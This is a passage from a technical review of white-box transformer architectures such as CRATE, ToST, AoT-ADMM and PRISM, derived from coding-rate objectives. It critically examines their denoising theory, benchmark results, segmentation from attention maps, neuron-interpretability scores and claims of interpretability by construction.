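$$Z \leftarrow Z + \eta\sum_{k=1}^{K}U_kU_k^\top Z\;\varphi\!\left(Z^\top U_kU_k^\top Z\right),$$

where $\varphi$ applies a softmax to each column and then a threshold. Weights above $\tau$ become $\tau$, and all others become zero. The signal-to-noise ratio of a group is the overall size of its tokens' components inside their own subspace, divided by the size of their components outside it. The main theorem states that every layer multiplies this ratio by $1 + \eta\tau$, with high probability. Mathematicians call this a linear rate, although the growth is exponential in the number of layers. With $\eta\tau = 0.5$, for example, 12 layers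 would raise the ratio about 130 times.

The theorem assumes that

- the subspaces are known, mutually orthogonal and equal in dimension, and the groups are equal in size;
- signal and noise are independent Gaussians, as in the formula above;
- the number of tokens $N$ is large, the subspace dimension $p$ is at least of order $\log N$, and the noise level $\delta$ is at most of order $\sqrt{\log N / p}$;
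- the threshold $\tau$ lies just above one half or higher, up to a limit close to 1.

The proof requires $p \ge 64(\sqrt{\ln N} + 1)^2$. For 197 tokens, that is about 700 dimensions per subspace, compared with 64 in a ViT-Base head. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the effect may also occur in smaller subspaces.

The proof also shows how the denoising works. In the head for its own subspace, a token's score with itself is its squared projected length, about $p$, far above its scores with other tokens. The softmax therefore gives the token itself more than half the weight, and the threshold removes the other weights. In every other head, no token gets more than half the weight, so the output is zero. Each layer thus adds $\eta\tau$ times the token's own signal and leaves the noise unchanged. No information passes between tokens, although that is the usual purpose of attention.

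One step of the proof is doubtful for deep networks. The bound that keeps the weights in the other heads below one half applies only to tokens of the original length. As the signal grows from layer to layer, the softmax becomes sharper, and the weight of a token from another group could exceed one half and pass the threshold. The step holds for the first layer, but later layers need a further condition, such as weaker noise.

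### Signal-to-noise ratio and the compression term

A rising signal-to-noise ratio does not answer the objection that CRATE's attention step raises $R^c$, because the ratio can rise without $R^c$ falling. In the theorem's setting, the signal grows and the noise stays fixed, so the projections onto every subspace grow and CRATE's compression term $R^c(Z \mid U)$ rises with every layer.

Normalization would stop the rise but wouldn't turn it into a fall. Let $s^2$ be the variance of the signal and $n^2$ that of the noise, per direction. With $K$ groups of equal size, the mean squared projection onto any direction of any subspace is

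$$\frac{1}{K}\left(s^2 + (K-1)\,n^2\right),$$

because one group contributes signal and the other $K - 1$ contribute noise. A token's squared length is about $p\,(s^2 + (K-1)\,n^2)$, which contains the same sum. If normalization holds the length fixed, it also holds the mean squared projections fixed, and with many tokens in each group, $R^c$ barely changes however clean the tokens become. The theorem supports the view that attention can denoise tokens under ideal conditions. It doesn't show that attention descends on $R^c$, and it raises the question of whether $R^c$ is a good measure of denoising in the first place.

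### Attention-only networks on images and text

The networks that Wang and colleagues trained differ from the one in the theorem. They use a softmax without the threshold, so the other heads no longer return zero and can also amplify noise. They also learn the subspaces by backpropagation. The parameter counts of the language models are consistent with two full-size matrices per layer, which suggests that the output matrix is learned separately, as in CRATE, whereas the theorem reuses the $U_k$.

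On ImageNet-1K, after pre-training on ImageNet-21K, the version with subspace attention reached 71.7%, compared with 79.5% for CRATE. This 7.8-point gap is larger than Wang and colleagues suggest when they describe the result as slightly worse performance with nearly half the parameters, 22 million against 39 million. CRATE's count also includes the large pre-training classifier, so the networks themselves may be much closer in size.

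A second version uses ordinary attention with separate query, key and value matrices. Trained on ImageNet-1K alone for 150 epochs, it scored 69.5% with 15 million parameters, compared with 72.4% for a ViT with 22 million. This result better supports removing the MLP, but this version lacks the shared matrix that the derivation requires.

The language models show the same pattern. All four in the table were trained on OpenWebText. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

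| Model | Query, key and value | MLP | Layers | Parameters | Loss on WikiText | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-only, Base | Shared matrix | No | 24 | 102 million | 4.65 | 25% |
| Attention-only, Medium | Shared matrix | No | 36 | 182 million | 4.22 | 29% |
| Attention-only, Base | Separate matrices | No | 24 | 122 million | 4.19 | 38% |
| GPT-2 Base | Separate matrices | Yes | 12 | 124 million | 4.13 | 40% |

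The network without MLPs nearly matches GPT-2 when it has separate matrices and twice as many layers. With the shared matrix, it falls well behind on LAMBADA, even at 182 million parameters. Wang and colleagues found that MLPs speed up training, but conclude that they bring "only marginal performance gains". That conclusion is reasonable for the language models with separate matrices, but it doesn't describe the image results. In a smaller test, attention-only networks with 32 layers learned to fit linear functions from examples in their input almost as well as a 16-layer transformer with MLPs.

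### Moving the expansion term into the training loss

ToST and the attention-only transformer, like CRATE, have no step designed to raise $R$. *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* uses the training loss for this instead. The loss comes from LeJEPA, a method for learning from unlabelled images. It brings the vectors of different crops of one image together and pushes the distribution of all vectors towards a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. For a fixed total variance, this equal spread also maximizes the coding rate. The paper proves that the coding rate and the Gaussian term of the loss both penalize small deviations from equal spread in proportion to their squared size.

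The match is looser than it sounds because LeJEPA spreads out vectors from many images, with one vector per crop, while the $R$ in sparse rate reduction concerns the tokens within one image. A network could meet LeJEPA's requirement even if the tokens within each image stay close together.

The layers handle the remaining terms, $R^c$ and the sparsity penalty, with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). This algorithm makes two copies of the unknown, improves each for one term, and gradually forces them to agree. Let $Z$ be the copy for compression, $V$ the sparse copy and $Y$ a running record of their disagreement. One layer computes

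$$\begin{aligned}
Z_{\text{new}} &= (1 - a - b)\,Z + a\,\mathrm{MSSA}(Z) + b\,(V - Y),\\
V_{\text{new}} &= \mathrm{ReLU}(Z_{\text{new}} + Y - \theta),\\
Y_{\text{new}} &= Y + Z_{\text{new}} - V_{\text{new}}.
\end{aligned}$$

The coefficients in the first line are learned, but they must be non-negative and sum to 1. Unlike CRATE's code, this layer keeps the shrinkage factor in front of $Z$, so attention replaces part of a token instead of adding to all of it. The ReLU produces sparsity without a dictionary. The layer still uses the approximations that lead to the softmax.

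Both this network, AoT-ADMM, and CRATE were pre-trained with LeJEPA on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and a linear classifier on their frozen features gave these accuracies:

| Base models | Parameters | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE | 21.44 million | 89.18% | 63.56% |
| AoT-ADMM | 14.36 million | 88.88% | 63.54% |
| Attention-only transformer of 2025 | 14.35 million | 84.20% | 57.48% |

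AoT-ADMM is smaller than CRATE because it has no dictionaries, and it needs less than half as much computation. It gains 4.7 and 6.1 points over the earlier attention-only design with almost no extra parameters. The ReLU and the two additional states must account for the gain, but no experiment separates their effects. The number of remaining parameters is again consistent with two full-size matrices per layer, although the derived formula has only one.

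After pre-training on ImageNet-1K and fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, AoT-ADMM reached 95.25% and CRATE 96.01%. The paper reports no ImageNet accuracy. It also describes ordinary ViTs in which a ReLU replaces every MLP. With help from a teacher network, the Small version scored 93.67% on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.58% for the original. However, CIFAR-10 is an easy test, with ten classes of small photographs. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues' ordinary-attention model scored 2.9 points lower without the MLP, even though the version without it appears to be deeper.

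### Separating signal from noise

Huang (2026), in *PRISM*, assigns separate subspaces to signal and noise. The objective is

$$R(Z \mid U_s) - \lambda R(Z \mid U_n),$$

which is high when tokens spread out within the signal subspaces $U_s$ and stay compact within the noise subspaces $U_n$. The resulting layer adds subspace attention for the signal heads and subtracts $\lambda$ times subspace attention for the noise heads.

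Yu and colleagues derive adding subspace attention as a step that lowers a coding rate, whereas Huang derives it as a step that raises one. Both use the same kind of softmax approximation. In Hu and colleagues' simulation, adding attention raised $R^c$ at every layer. This favours Huang's reading of what the operation does, although the series in CRATE's derivation gives the attention term the opposite sign.

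Other parts of PRISM are not derived from the objective. Huang gives signal and noise heads different position encodings so that signal heads follow long-range relations and noise heads follow local ones. The encodings multiply a base constant by $\pi$ for signal heads and divide it by $\pi$ for noise heads. Huang chose an irrational factor by analogy with resonance in mechanics, but acknowledges that the experiments don't separate the effect of irrationality from that of simply changing the constant. The feed-forward block, an MLP, is not derived either. The subtraction is also weak, because $\lambda$ rises only from 0.01 to 0.1 during training.

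A 124-million-parameter PRISM reached a loss of about 3.10 on OpenWebText, compared with about 2.85 for GPT-2. Huang reused the settings of a 50-million-parameter model without tuning them. The smaller model had a lower loss than GPT-2 on a collection of simple children's stories, but that GPT-2 had only 22 million parameters. Huang labels the work preliminary.

### Which parts the objective determines

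| Design | Part that follows from the derivation | Parts chosen separately | Largest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToST | Scaling of each direction by its mean square | MLP, output matrix, rescaled group weights, final class-token layers | 68 million on ImageNet, 655 million on text |
| Attention-only transformer | Subspace attention with a threshold | Plain softmax, layer normalization, apparently the output matrix | 22 million on ImageNet, 182 million on text |
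| AoT-ADMM | Three-part update with a ReLU | Learned mixing coefficients, apparently the output matrix | 15 million, pre-trained on ImageNet and tested on CIFAR |
| PRISM | Added signal attention and subtracted noise attention | Position encodings, feed-forward block, schedule for $\lambda$ | 124 million on text |

The coding rate can lead to different attention layers, because the layer depends as much on the choice of algorithm and approximation as on the objective. ToST, unlike the other three, does not compare tokens with each other, and PRISM uses the same operation as CRATE for the opposite purpose.

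The derivations most consistently produce a single matrix shared by the queries, keys and values. Standard transformers do better without this sharing, both in the language models above and in Yu and colleagues' experiments with CRATE on ImageNet. None of these four designs has been tested on images at close to the 527 million parameters of CRATE-α-Huge, so it is still unknown whether ToST's small deficit on ImageNet persists in larger models.

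## What the learned features and attention maps show

Sharing one matrix among queries, keys and values lowers accuracy, but CRATE's designers credit it with helping some attention maps outline the objects in an image. The outlines appear when CRATE is trained to classify images, although the training data contain no outlines. Yu, Chu and colleagues argued in *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers* (2024) that this ability comes from the white-box design.

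In the longer CRATE paper, Yu and colleagues call such evidence "post hoc interpretability" because it comes from examining a network after training. The derivation does not predict which objects or words a head or neuron will respond to. Buchanan and colleagues also list interpretability among the questions to ask about CRATE models after they are built.

### From attention weights to object masks

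Segmentation means marking which parts of an image belong to an object. The class token's attention offers a way to do this without further training. In head $k$, the class token gives patch $i$ the weight

$$a_{k,i} = \frac{\exp\!\left((U_k^\top z_i)^\top (U_k^\top z_{\text{class}})\right)}{\sum_j \exp\!\left((U_k^\top z_j)^\top (U_k^\top z_{\text{class}})\right)}.$$

With patches 8 pixels wide, the attention weights form a 28 × 28 heat map. For a ViT, the heat map uses the class token's query and the patches' keys instead of the shared projections.

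To turn the heat map into a mask, Yu and colleagues mark the 60% of patches with the highest weights. They compare this mask with a hand-drawn one by dividing the number of patches in both masks by the number in either, a ratio known as intersection over union. For each class of object in an image, they keep the score of the head whose mask fits best, and then average these scores. They use 1,449 images from PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard segmentation dataset.

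CRATE and the ViTs had the same pre-training on ImageNet-21K. CRATE scored 23.9% at the Small size and 23.6% at the Base size, while ViTs with the same dimensions scored 14.1% and 19.2%. The gap narrows from 9.8 points to 4.4 because the ViT improved at the larger size and CRATE did not.

These percentages are hard to judge without a baseline. If a mask always covers 60% of the image and the object fills 20% of it, even a perfect ranking of patches scores only 20/60, or 33%. A random choice of patches would score about 18%. The paper reports no random baseline, so the ViTs' masks may be close to chance, and CRATE's may be only moderately better. (This calculation follows the paper's description of the method. Keeping the patches that hold 60% of the total attention would instead produce masks of varying size.)

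Choosing the best head also requires the true mask, so nobody could obtain these scores on an unlabelled image. The choice favours both designs, but it means the scores measure whether some head outlines the object, not whether we know in advance which one does.

### Finding objects with MaskCut

MaskCut, a method for finding objects without annotations, avoids the choice of head by grouping patches that resemble each other. For CRATE, the similarity of patches $i$ and $j$ is the sum of their dot products over all heads:

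$$M_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(U_k^\top z_i)^\top(U_k^\top z_j).$$

MaskCut sets similarities below 0.15 to zero. It then looks for a division of the patches into groups $A$ and $B$ that makes the following cost small:

$$\frac{\mathrm{cut}(A,B)}{\mathrm{vol}(A)} + \frac{\mathrm{cut}(A,B)}{\mathrm{vol}(B)}.$$

Here $\mathrm{cut}(A,B)$ is the total similarity between the two groups, and $\mathrm{vol}(A)$ is the total similarity between the patches in $A$ and all patches. The denominators penalize splitting off a single patch. For example, if two object patches and two background patches have a similarity of 0.9 within each pair and 0.2 across pairs, separating the pairs gives the lower, preferred value of 0.62, while isolating one patch gives 1.33. Both values ignore each patch's similarity with itself. One group becomes the first object's mask. MaskCut then removes those patches and repeats the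 process for up to three objects per image.

Yu and colleagues tested the masks on 5,000 images from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. The usual COCO score is average precision (AP), which has a maximum of 100. A predicted mask counts as correct if its intersection over union with a true mask exceeds a threshold. AP combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of true objects found, and is averaged over thresholds from 50% to 95%. The table also gives the AP for boxes drawn tightly around the masks.

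| Model, with 8-pixel patches | Training | VOC overlap | COCO box AP | COCO mask AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Small | Class labels | 23.9% | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| CRATE-Base | Class labels | 23.6% | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| ViT-Small | Class labels | 14.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-Base | Class labels | 19.2% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| CRATE-α-Base | Class labels | Not reported | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| CRATE-α-Large | Class labels | Not reported | 2.0 | 1.4 |
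| ViT-Small | DINO, no labels | 27.0% | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| ViT-Base | DINO, no labels | 27.3% | 2.5 | 1.8 |

CRATE-Base's mask AP is 1.0 out of 100, two and a half times ViT-Base's. At the most lenient threshold, which requires only 50% overlap, CRATE-Base scores 2.2. The low scores are partly due to the procedure, which returns at most three masks per image and builds them from coarse patches. Yu and colleagues also left out its usual final step, which smooths the edges. The scores can be used to rank the models, but none of the models is a usable object detector.

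Yang and colleagues conclude from the CRATE-α results that their design preserves and even improves semantic interpretability. The evidence for an improvement is weak. CRATE-α-Base is 0.1 points ahead of the original CRATE in mask AP, and the two are equal at the lenient threshold. The CRATE and ViT scores also come from the earlier paper, which used a different training recipe. CRATE-α's gain of 0.3 points from Base to Large is hard to attribute to the white-box design, since supervised ViTs improved by 0.4 points from Small to Base and there is no supervised ViT-Large for comparison.

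### Which block produces the outlines

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues measured segmentation in CRATE-Small, ViT-Small and the two hybrids from their accuracy experiments.

| Model | Attention | Second block | VOC overlap | COCO box AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE | Subspace | Sparse coding | 23.9% | 0.8 |
| CRATE-MLP | Subspace | MLP | 22.0% | 0.2 |
| CRATE-MHSA | Standard | Sparse coding | 18.4% | 0.0 |
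| ViT | Standard | MLP | 14.1% | 0.0 |

On VOC, putting subspace attention into a ViT raises the score by 7.9 points, and putting in the sparse coding block raises it by 4.3. The attention maps are consistent with this ranking, since clear outlines appear in every version with subspace attention, including one whose sparse coding block permits negative entries.

A plausible reason is that a CRATE head uses the same matrix for queries and keys. It therefore gives more weight to tokens with similar projections, so the class token's attention map also shows how similar each token's projection is to the class token's. But any transformer could use one matrix for both without using the coding rate, so the experiment supports sharing the matrix more directly than it supports the coding-rate objective.

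The COCO results suggest a different cause. Subspace attention alone raises box AP only from 0.0 to 0.2, while using both derived blocks raises it to 0.8. Yu and colleagues emphasize the VOC result and don't explain the disagreement. They also list CRATE-Small's box AP as 1.1 in their main comparison and 0.8 in these results, so small differences in AP are weak evidence.

The outlines develop in the later layers and during training. MaskCut's scores for CRATE-Base rise over the last six layers, which Yu and colleagues connect to the design, in which every layer improves the same objective. The supervised ViT's scores also rise slightly in its later layers but stay much lower. In CRATE-Small, the box AP rises during training. An untrained CRATE has the same derivation as a trained one, so the derivation alone doesn't produce the outlines.

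### The same effect in ordinary vision transformers

Researchers first observed object outlines of this kind in ViTs trained with DINO, which uses no class labels. These ViTs have standard attention and MLP blocks, yet they score higher than CRATE on both datasets, with 27.3% against 23.6% on VOC at the Base size and a mask AP of 1.8 against 1.0 on COCO. Even CRATE-α-Large has a lower mask AP than the much smaller DINO-trained ViT-Small.

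Readable attention maps can therefore emerge without a derived architecture, but CRATE shows that with the right constraint on attention, ordinary training on class labels can produce much of the effect that previously seemed to need DINO. Yu and colleagues make this argument and name matching DINO's performance as a goal for future work.

A network can represent object boundaries clearly without using them to choose a label. In the DINO comparison, ViT-Small classifies photographs more accurately than CRATE-Small, although its attention maps outline objects less well.

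### What individual heads respond to

Yu and colleagues also claim that single heads of CRATE correspond to parts of animals. They ran a few images, such as one of a horse, through a trained model and manually inspected the attention maps in the second-to-last layer. They selected four heads that seemed meaningful and labelled them "leg", "body", "face" and "ear". On other images, the regions highlighted by the same heads often match these labels.

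These pictures illustrate the claim, but the paper doesn't report how often the "leg" head highlights legs, how often it highlights something else, or how many heads have no obvious meaning. It also doesn't apply the same search to a DINO-trained ViT. A dataset with labelled animal parts could be used to measure how reliably heads match parts, by choosing the heads on one set of images and scoring them on another.

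A second set of pictures uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the patch features vary most. Yu and colleagues computed these directions for several images of one class, displayed the first three as red, green and blue, and removed the background. In CRATE's pictures, similar parts of different animals have similar colours, such as red for horses' legs. The ViT's colours are less orderly. This suggests that CRATE's features encode parts consistently, but again there is no score to measure that consistency.

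Another experiment added random noise to images and displayed the attention maps of all six heads in one layer of CRATE-Small. Heads that highlighted edges hardly changed, while a head that highlighted the texture of a door shifted towards edges as more pixels became noisy. A label such as "door texture" would therefore describe this head only on clean images.

### Scoring neurons in language models

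The most systematic evidence about individual units comes from language models. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (Bai and Ma, 2024) compares CRATE models trained to predict the next token with GPT-2 models of the same depth and width. The CRATE models use the sparse coding block from CRATE-α without its separate output dictionary and skip connection. A neuron here means one entry of the sparse code in CRATE or one hidden unit of the MLP in GPT-2.

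They scored neurons with a method that researchers at OpenAI introduced in 2023:

1. Collect text excerpts and record how strongly the neuron responds to each token.
2. Give some of these excerpts and responses to a language model, which writes a short description of what activates the neuron.
3. Give the description and a set of excerpts, without the recorded responses, to a second language model, which predicts the neuron's response to each token.
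4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual responses.

Mistral-7B generated the descriptions and LLaMA-2-7B made the predictions. Bai and Ma used three versions of the test. Two use 64-token excerpts. One of these mixes random excerpts with those that activate the neuron most, and the other uses only random excerpts. The third version, based on a method from Anthropic, uses excerpts of eight tokens or fewer that cover the neuron's whole range of responses. The table gives average correlations multiplied by 100, with CRATE first and GPT-2 second.

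| Layers | Strongest and random excerpts | Random excerpts only | Short excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 / 8.8 | 4.8 / 8.9 | 10.1 / 14.2 |
| 2 | 8.1 / 4.2 | 7.0 / 2.0 | 11.4 / 10.2 |
| 3 | 9.1 / 3.6 | 8.4 / 1.4 | 11.2 / 9.2 |
| 6 | 8.0 / 5.4 | 6.4 / 3.1 | 10.4 / 8.5 |
| 12 | 6.8 / 6.3 | 5.1 / 2.7 | 8.9 / 8.7 |

CRATE scores higher than GPT-2 at every depth except in the one-layer models, where GPT-2 is clearly ahead. Bai and Ma's abstract reports a relative improvement of up to 103%, which is the six-layer result on random excerpts, where the correlation rises from 0.03 to 0.06. For the 12-layer models, the gains on the other two tests are 0.5 and 0.2 points. With correlations this low, the descriptions predict very little about the average neuron in either design.

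A neuron can have a clear pattern and still score low, because either language model may fail. Bai and Ma show a GPT-2 neuron whose most strongly activating short excerpts mostly contain a 95% confidence interval, a pattern that a human reader notices at once. The neuron scored −0.32 on one test and 0.07 on another.

CRATE's advantage also depends on the strength of the second language model. Bai and Ma repeated the test on strongest and random excerpts with LLaMA-2-70B, which is ten times larger. Averaged over layers, the advantage fell from 3.4 points to less than 0.2 in the two-layer models and from 4.6 to 1.6 in the three-layer models, but stayed at about 2.6 in the six-layer models. They say that the larger model doesn't affect their essential conclusions, which seems right for the six-layer models but too strong a claim for the two-layer models.

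### Sparsity and the cost in loss

Bai and Ma attribute the higher scores to built-in sparse coding, yet they report in an appendix that CRATE's scored activations are less sparse than GPT-2's. They reply that the tokens passed between GPT-2's layers are not sparse at all. But their version of CRATE multiplies the sparse code by the dictionary before passing it on, so its tokens are not sparse either.

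The difference in sparsity may instead affect the test. A neuron that rarely responds will be inactive in most random excerpts, which leaves little variation to predict. If every response is zero, the correlation is undefined. This would lower GPT-2's scores most on random excerpts, where CRATE has its largest relative advantage. CRATE's advantage is smaller on short excerpts, a test that Bai and Ma describe as biased towards sparse activations. Comparing neurons that respond equally often would show how much of CRATE's advantage remains.

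CRATE also predicts text less well than GPT-2. Its loss is 4.06 with one layer, 3.55 with two and 3.46 with three, compared with GPT-2's 3.83, 3.23 and 3.11. The difference of 0.35 at three layers means CRATE typically gives the correct next token about 30% less probability than GPT-2 does. Even the two-layer GPT-2 has a lower loss than the three-layer CRATE, with almost the same number of parameters.

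Bai and Ma compared two checkpoints of the same CRATE model to test whether poorer prediction explains the higher scores. The later checkpoint had a lower loss and a higher score, so worse prediction does not by itself produce more readable neurons. They also compared a 12-layer CRATE with a six-layer GPT-2, each with about 81 million parameters, and CRATE scored higher on all three tests. Neither check compares CRATE and GPT-2 at equal loss.

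### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Researchers typically use a sparse autoencoder to look for readable features in an ordinary model. This small network, trained after the main model, rewrites one layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a larger set. Bai and Ma trained autoencoders for the models with one, two and three layers.

How autoencoder features compare with neurons depends on the excerpts used for scoring. With strongest and random excerpts, the autoencoder features of the three-layer GPT-2 average 6.4, above GPT-2's own neurons at 3.6 but below CRATE's at 9.1. On short excerpts, the autoencoder features score higher than the neurons of either model, although the features' scores drop in deeper layers. Bai and Ma explain that the autoencoder does worse on long excerpts because about 99% of its activations are zero.

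Bai and Ma also trained autoencoders on CRATE, which raised the score on short excerpts by 34.8 points, compared with 38.1 for GPT-2. They infer from the smaller gain that CRATE's representation was already closer to optimal. The figures appear to be totals over the six layers of the three models, or average gains of 5.8 and 6.4 points per layer. On that reading, the autoencoder features average about 17 for either model, well above the 11 for CRATE's own neurons, so CRATE's built-in sparse coding doesn't replace an autoencoder on this test.

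CRATE's advantage is convenience. Its code is available without extra training, whereas training an autoencoder for one layer took between four hours and a day on a single graphics card. Changing an autoencoder's features also distorts the model, because the autoencoder reconstructs the activations imperfectly. In the three-layer GPT-2, replacing one layer's activations with the reconstruction appears to raise the loss from 3.11 to between 3.29 and 3.39. But that is still lower than unmodified CRATE's 3.46, and researchers who only want to read the features don't need to change GPT-2.

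### Causal tests and replication

Heat maps and neuron descriptions show what a component responds to, but they don't show how it affects the model's output. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes circuit analysis as the search for the components that cause a model's behaviour. Researchers decompose the network, describe its parts and then validate the descriptions. They could validate the description of the "leg" head by switching it off and checking whether the model makes more mistakes on animals it had recognized by their legs.

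Bai and Ma activated single CRATE neurons by hand and listed the tokens whose probability rose most. In their examples, the tokens fit the neurons' descriptions. Bai and Ma did not report how often this happens or trace how several neurons or heads combine to produce an answer.

No one appears to have published a circuit-level study of CRATE or independently replicated the segmentation or neuron results. Yi Ma, whose group developed CRATE, co-wrote all three studies that report those results.

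## Whether a derived architecture is interpretable by construction

The studies of heads and neurons examine CRATE after training. Yu and colleagues also claim that CRATE is "mathematically fully interpretable" because of how they derived it, a claim that would not depend on such studies. In their longer paper, they apply this description to the objective, the operations in each layer and the learned representation.

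They don't set out the reasoning in steps, but it appears to be this:

1. Each layer carries out one step of an algorithm that improves a known objective.
2. Anyone who knows the objective understands what the layer does.
3. Anyone who understands every layer understands the network.

The argument works only if "understand" means the same thing throughout, and researchers use several standards for understanding a model.

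### Standards of interpretability

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post hoc explanation, which concerns what else we can learn from the model. He divides transparency into three levels. Simulatability applies to the whole model, decomposability to its components, and algorithmic transparency to its training algorithm.

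*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) defines a model as simulatable if a person can reasonably inspect all of it at once and calculate its output. A small decision tree passes this test, but CRATE-Base does not, because it needs about 6.4 billion multiplications per image, which would take a person about 200 years at one per second. ReduNet also fails. For images of 784 pixels in ten classes, a layer in the simplest version of ReduNet has one matrix for the whole dataset and one for each class, with more than 600,000 entries each.

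Decomposability requires an explanation for each input, parameter and calculation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) adds that the inputs themselves must be easy to interpret. ReduNet comes fairly close to this standard. Each of its layers moves every feature vector a small step along the gradient of the rate reduction. If the columns of $Z$ are the training images' features at that layer, the gradient for a vector $z$ in class $k$ is

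$$Ez - \frac{N_k}{N}C_kz, \qquad E = \alpha\left(I + \alpha ZZ^\top\right)^{-1}, \quad C_k = \alpha_k\left(I + \alpha_kZ_kZ_k^\top\right)^{-1},$$

with $\alpha = d/(N\epsilon^2)$ and $\alpha_k = d/(N_k\epsilon^2)$. The matrix $E$ spreads out all the features, while $C_k$ compresses those of class $k$. In the earlier example with two classes on perpendicular axes and $\epsilon^2 = 0.1$, $E$ multiplies both coordinates by 0.45. $C_1$ multiplies the horizontal coordinate by 0.48 and the vertical one by 10. The 10 has a simple explanation, which is that the training vectors of the first class have no vertical spread. For a new member of that class at $(1, 0.1)$, the gradient is $(0.22, -0.45)$, so a small step lengthens the vector along its class's axis and shortens it in the other direction.

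A new image has no label, so Chan and colleagues have ReduNet estimate its class from the lengths of the vectors $C_kz$, where a shorter vector indicates a better match. In this example the lengths are 1.1 for the first class and 10.0 for the second. Every matrix corresponds to a named class or to the data as a whole, and we can trace its entries back to the training images.

CRATE's derivation assigns each matrix a role but doesn't specify what its learned contents represent. CRATE-Base has 144 learned subspaces of 64 dimensions (12 heads in each of 12 layers) and 9,216 dictionary columns in total, none of them labeled with a class, object or texture. A single column of $U_k$ has no fixed meaning, because we can rotate the columns of $U_k$ among themselves and adjust the output matrix $W$ to match without changing the network's outputs. The smallest unit we could hope to interpret in a head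 is therefore the whole 64-dimensional subspace. Dictionary columns are better candidates for individual interpretation, because the ReLU acts on each entry separately and so rules out most such rotations.

ReduNet also does well on algorithmic transparency in Lipton's sense, because a formula gives its weights directly. CRATE learns its weights by backpropagation, as a ViT does, and has no comparable guarantee about what training will find. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) uses "algorithmic transparency" more loosely, for any model whose procedure a user can inspect through mathematical analysis, such as a classifier that copies the label of the most similar known example. CRATE meets this looser standard, but so does a ViT in one respect, since its equations are just as open to inspection.

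In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the Duke computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for models whose form makes them useful to the people who use them or respects what those people know about their field. One example is a medical score that adds points for a few symptoms. She distrusts explanations produced afterwards for a black box because they can misrepresent what it computes.

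CRATE's form is constrained too, but the constraint is on the geometry of its tokens. A doctor has no medical basis for judging whether tokens should lie on perpendicular subspaces, so knowing that they do would not help with checking a diagnosis. To explain a particular prediction, the doctor would still need the kind of after-the-fact analysis that Rudin wants to avoid. CRATE is therefore not inherently interpretable in her sense, and a ReduNet trained on raw pixels probably isn't either, although its class matrices bring it closer.

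### An objective with learned contents

The claim that each layer takes a step on a known objective has two problems. The implemented attention step can raise the compression term it is meant to lower, and the output matrix $W$, which accounts for a third of a CRATE layer's parameters, has no counterpart in the derivation.

Even if every step were exact, the derivation would specify only part of the objective. The compression term $R^c(Z \mid U)$ depends on the subspaces $U$, which training sets by backpropagation, separately for each layer. Someone who has read the derivation but not examined the weights knows that layer 7 should compress tokens towards some set of subspaces, but not which differences between images the layer preserves and which it discards.

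Suppose we train one copy of CRATE on correctly labelled photographs, train a second on photographs with shuffled labels, and leave a third untrained. All three have the same derivation, so the derivation cannot explain any difference in their behaviour. Yet these differences are most of what we want to understand about a classifier, including why only the first copy recognizes dogs.

The cross-entropy loss used in training makes the problem worse, because it rewards correct labels rather than compression or sparsity. If most wolves in the training photographs stand on snow, a subspace that captures snow can lower this loss as much as one that captures the shape of a wolf's face. The derivation permits either choice of $U$. Even if training fitted the subspaces perfectly to the tokens, we still wouldn't know whether a subspace represents snow or faces.

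### The same attention step from another objective

Knowing an objective that leads to a layer also doesn't settle what the layer does, because other objectives can lead to the same layer. We can show this for CRATE's attention. Take one token $z$, hold the image's input tokens $z_1, \dots, z_N$ fixed, and define

$$f(z) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp\!\left((U_k^\top z_i)^\top(U_k^\top z)\right).$$

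This function is large when $z$ has a high dot product with at least one input token in each head. Its gradient is

$$\nabla f(z) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}U_k\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_{k,i}\,U_k^\top z_i,$$

where the weights $w_{k,i}$ are the softmax of the dot products in head $k$. This is CRATE's attention with the derived output matrix and $\beta = 1$. Adding attention to a token, as the implemented layer does, is therefore a step of gradient ascent on $f$. Leaving aside layer normalization, the match is exact. It requires no truncated series, and the softmax appears by itself instead of replacing something else. Because $f$ is convex, the step always raises it, by at least the squared length of the correction.

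In the earlier example with four tokens in the plane, the attention step raises $f$ for the first token from 3.40 to 3.98. Applying the step to all four tokens also raises $R^c$, which the step is meant to lower. Here, "increases similarity to the tokens already present" describes the implemented operation more accurately than "compresses".

Several other accounts of attention use similar functions, and Hu and colleagues cite some of them. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer and colleagues, 2021) treats attention as memory retrieval. Its energy function penalizes the query's length, so the update replaces the query with a weighted average of stored patterns. In a CRATE head, the projected tokens would be both the stored patterns and the queries. *Energy Transformer* (Hoover and colleagues, 2023) defines one energy function over all the tokens. When all of them can move, changing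 one token also affects the others' scores, which adds a second term to the gradient. *Transformers from an Optimization Perspective* (Yongyi Yang and colleagues, 2022) looks for an energy function whose descent steps correspond to the layers of a transformer.

Yu and colleagues object to this last kind of work, saying that objectives reverse-engineered from an existing network are usually too complex to interpret and that the properties of the best representation under them remain unclear. The function $f$ fits on one line, so it isn't too complex, but the second objection applies because $f$ can grow without limit as $z$ gets longer and so has no maximum that could serve as a goal. Rate reduction has theorems about its optimal representations, which is a good reason to prefer it when designing a network. But explaining an existing layer requires a function that matches what the layer computes,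 and $f$ does this better than rate reduction.

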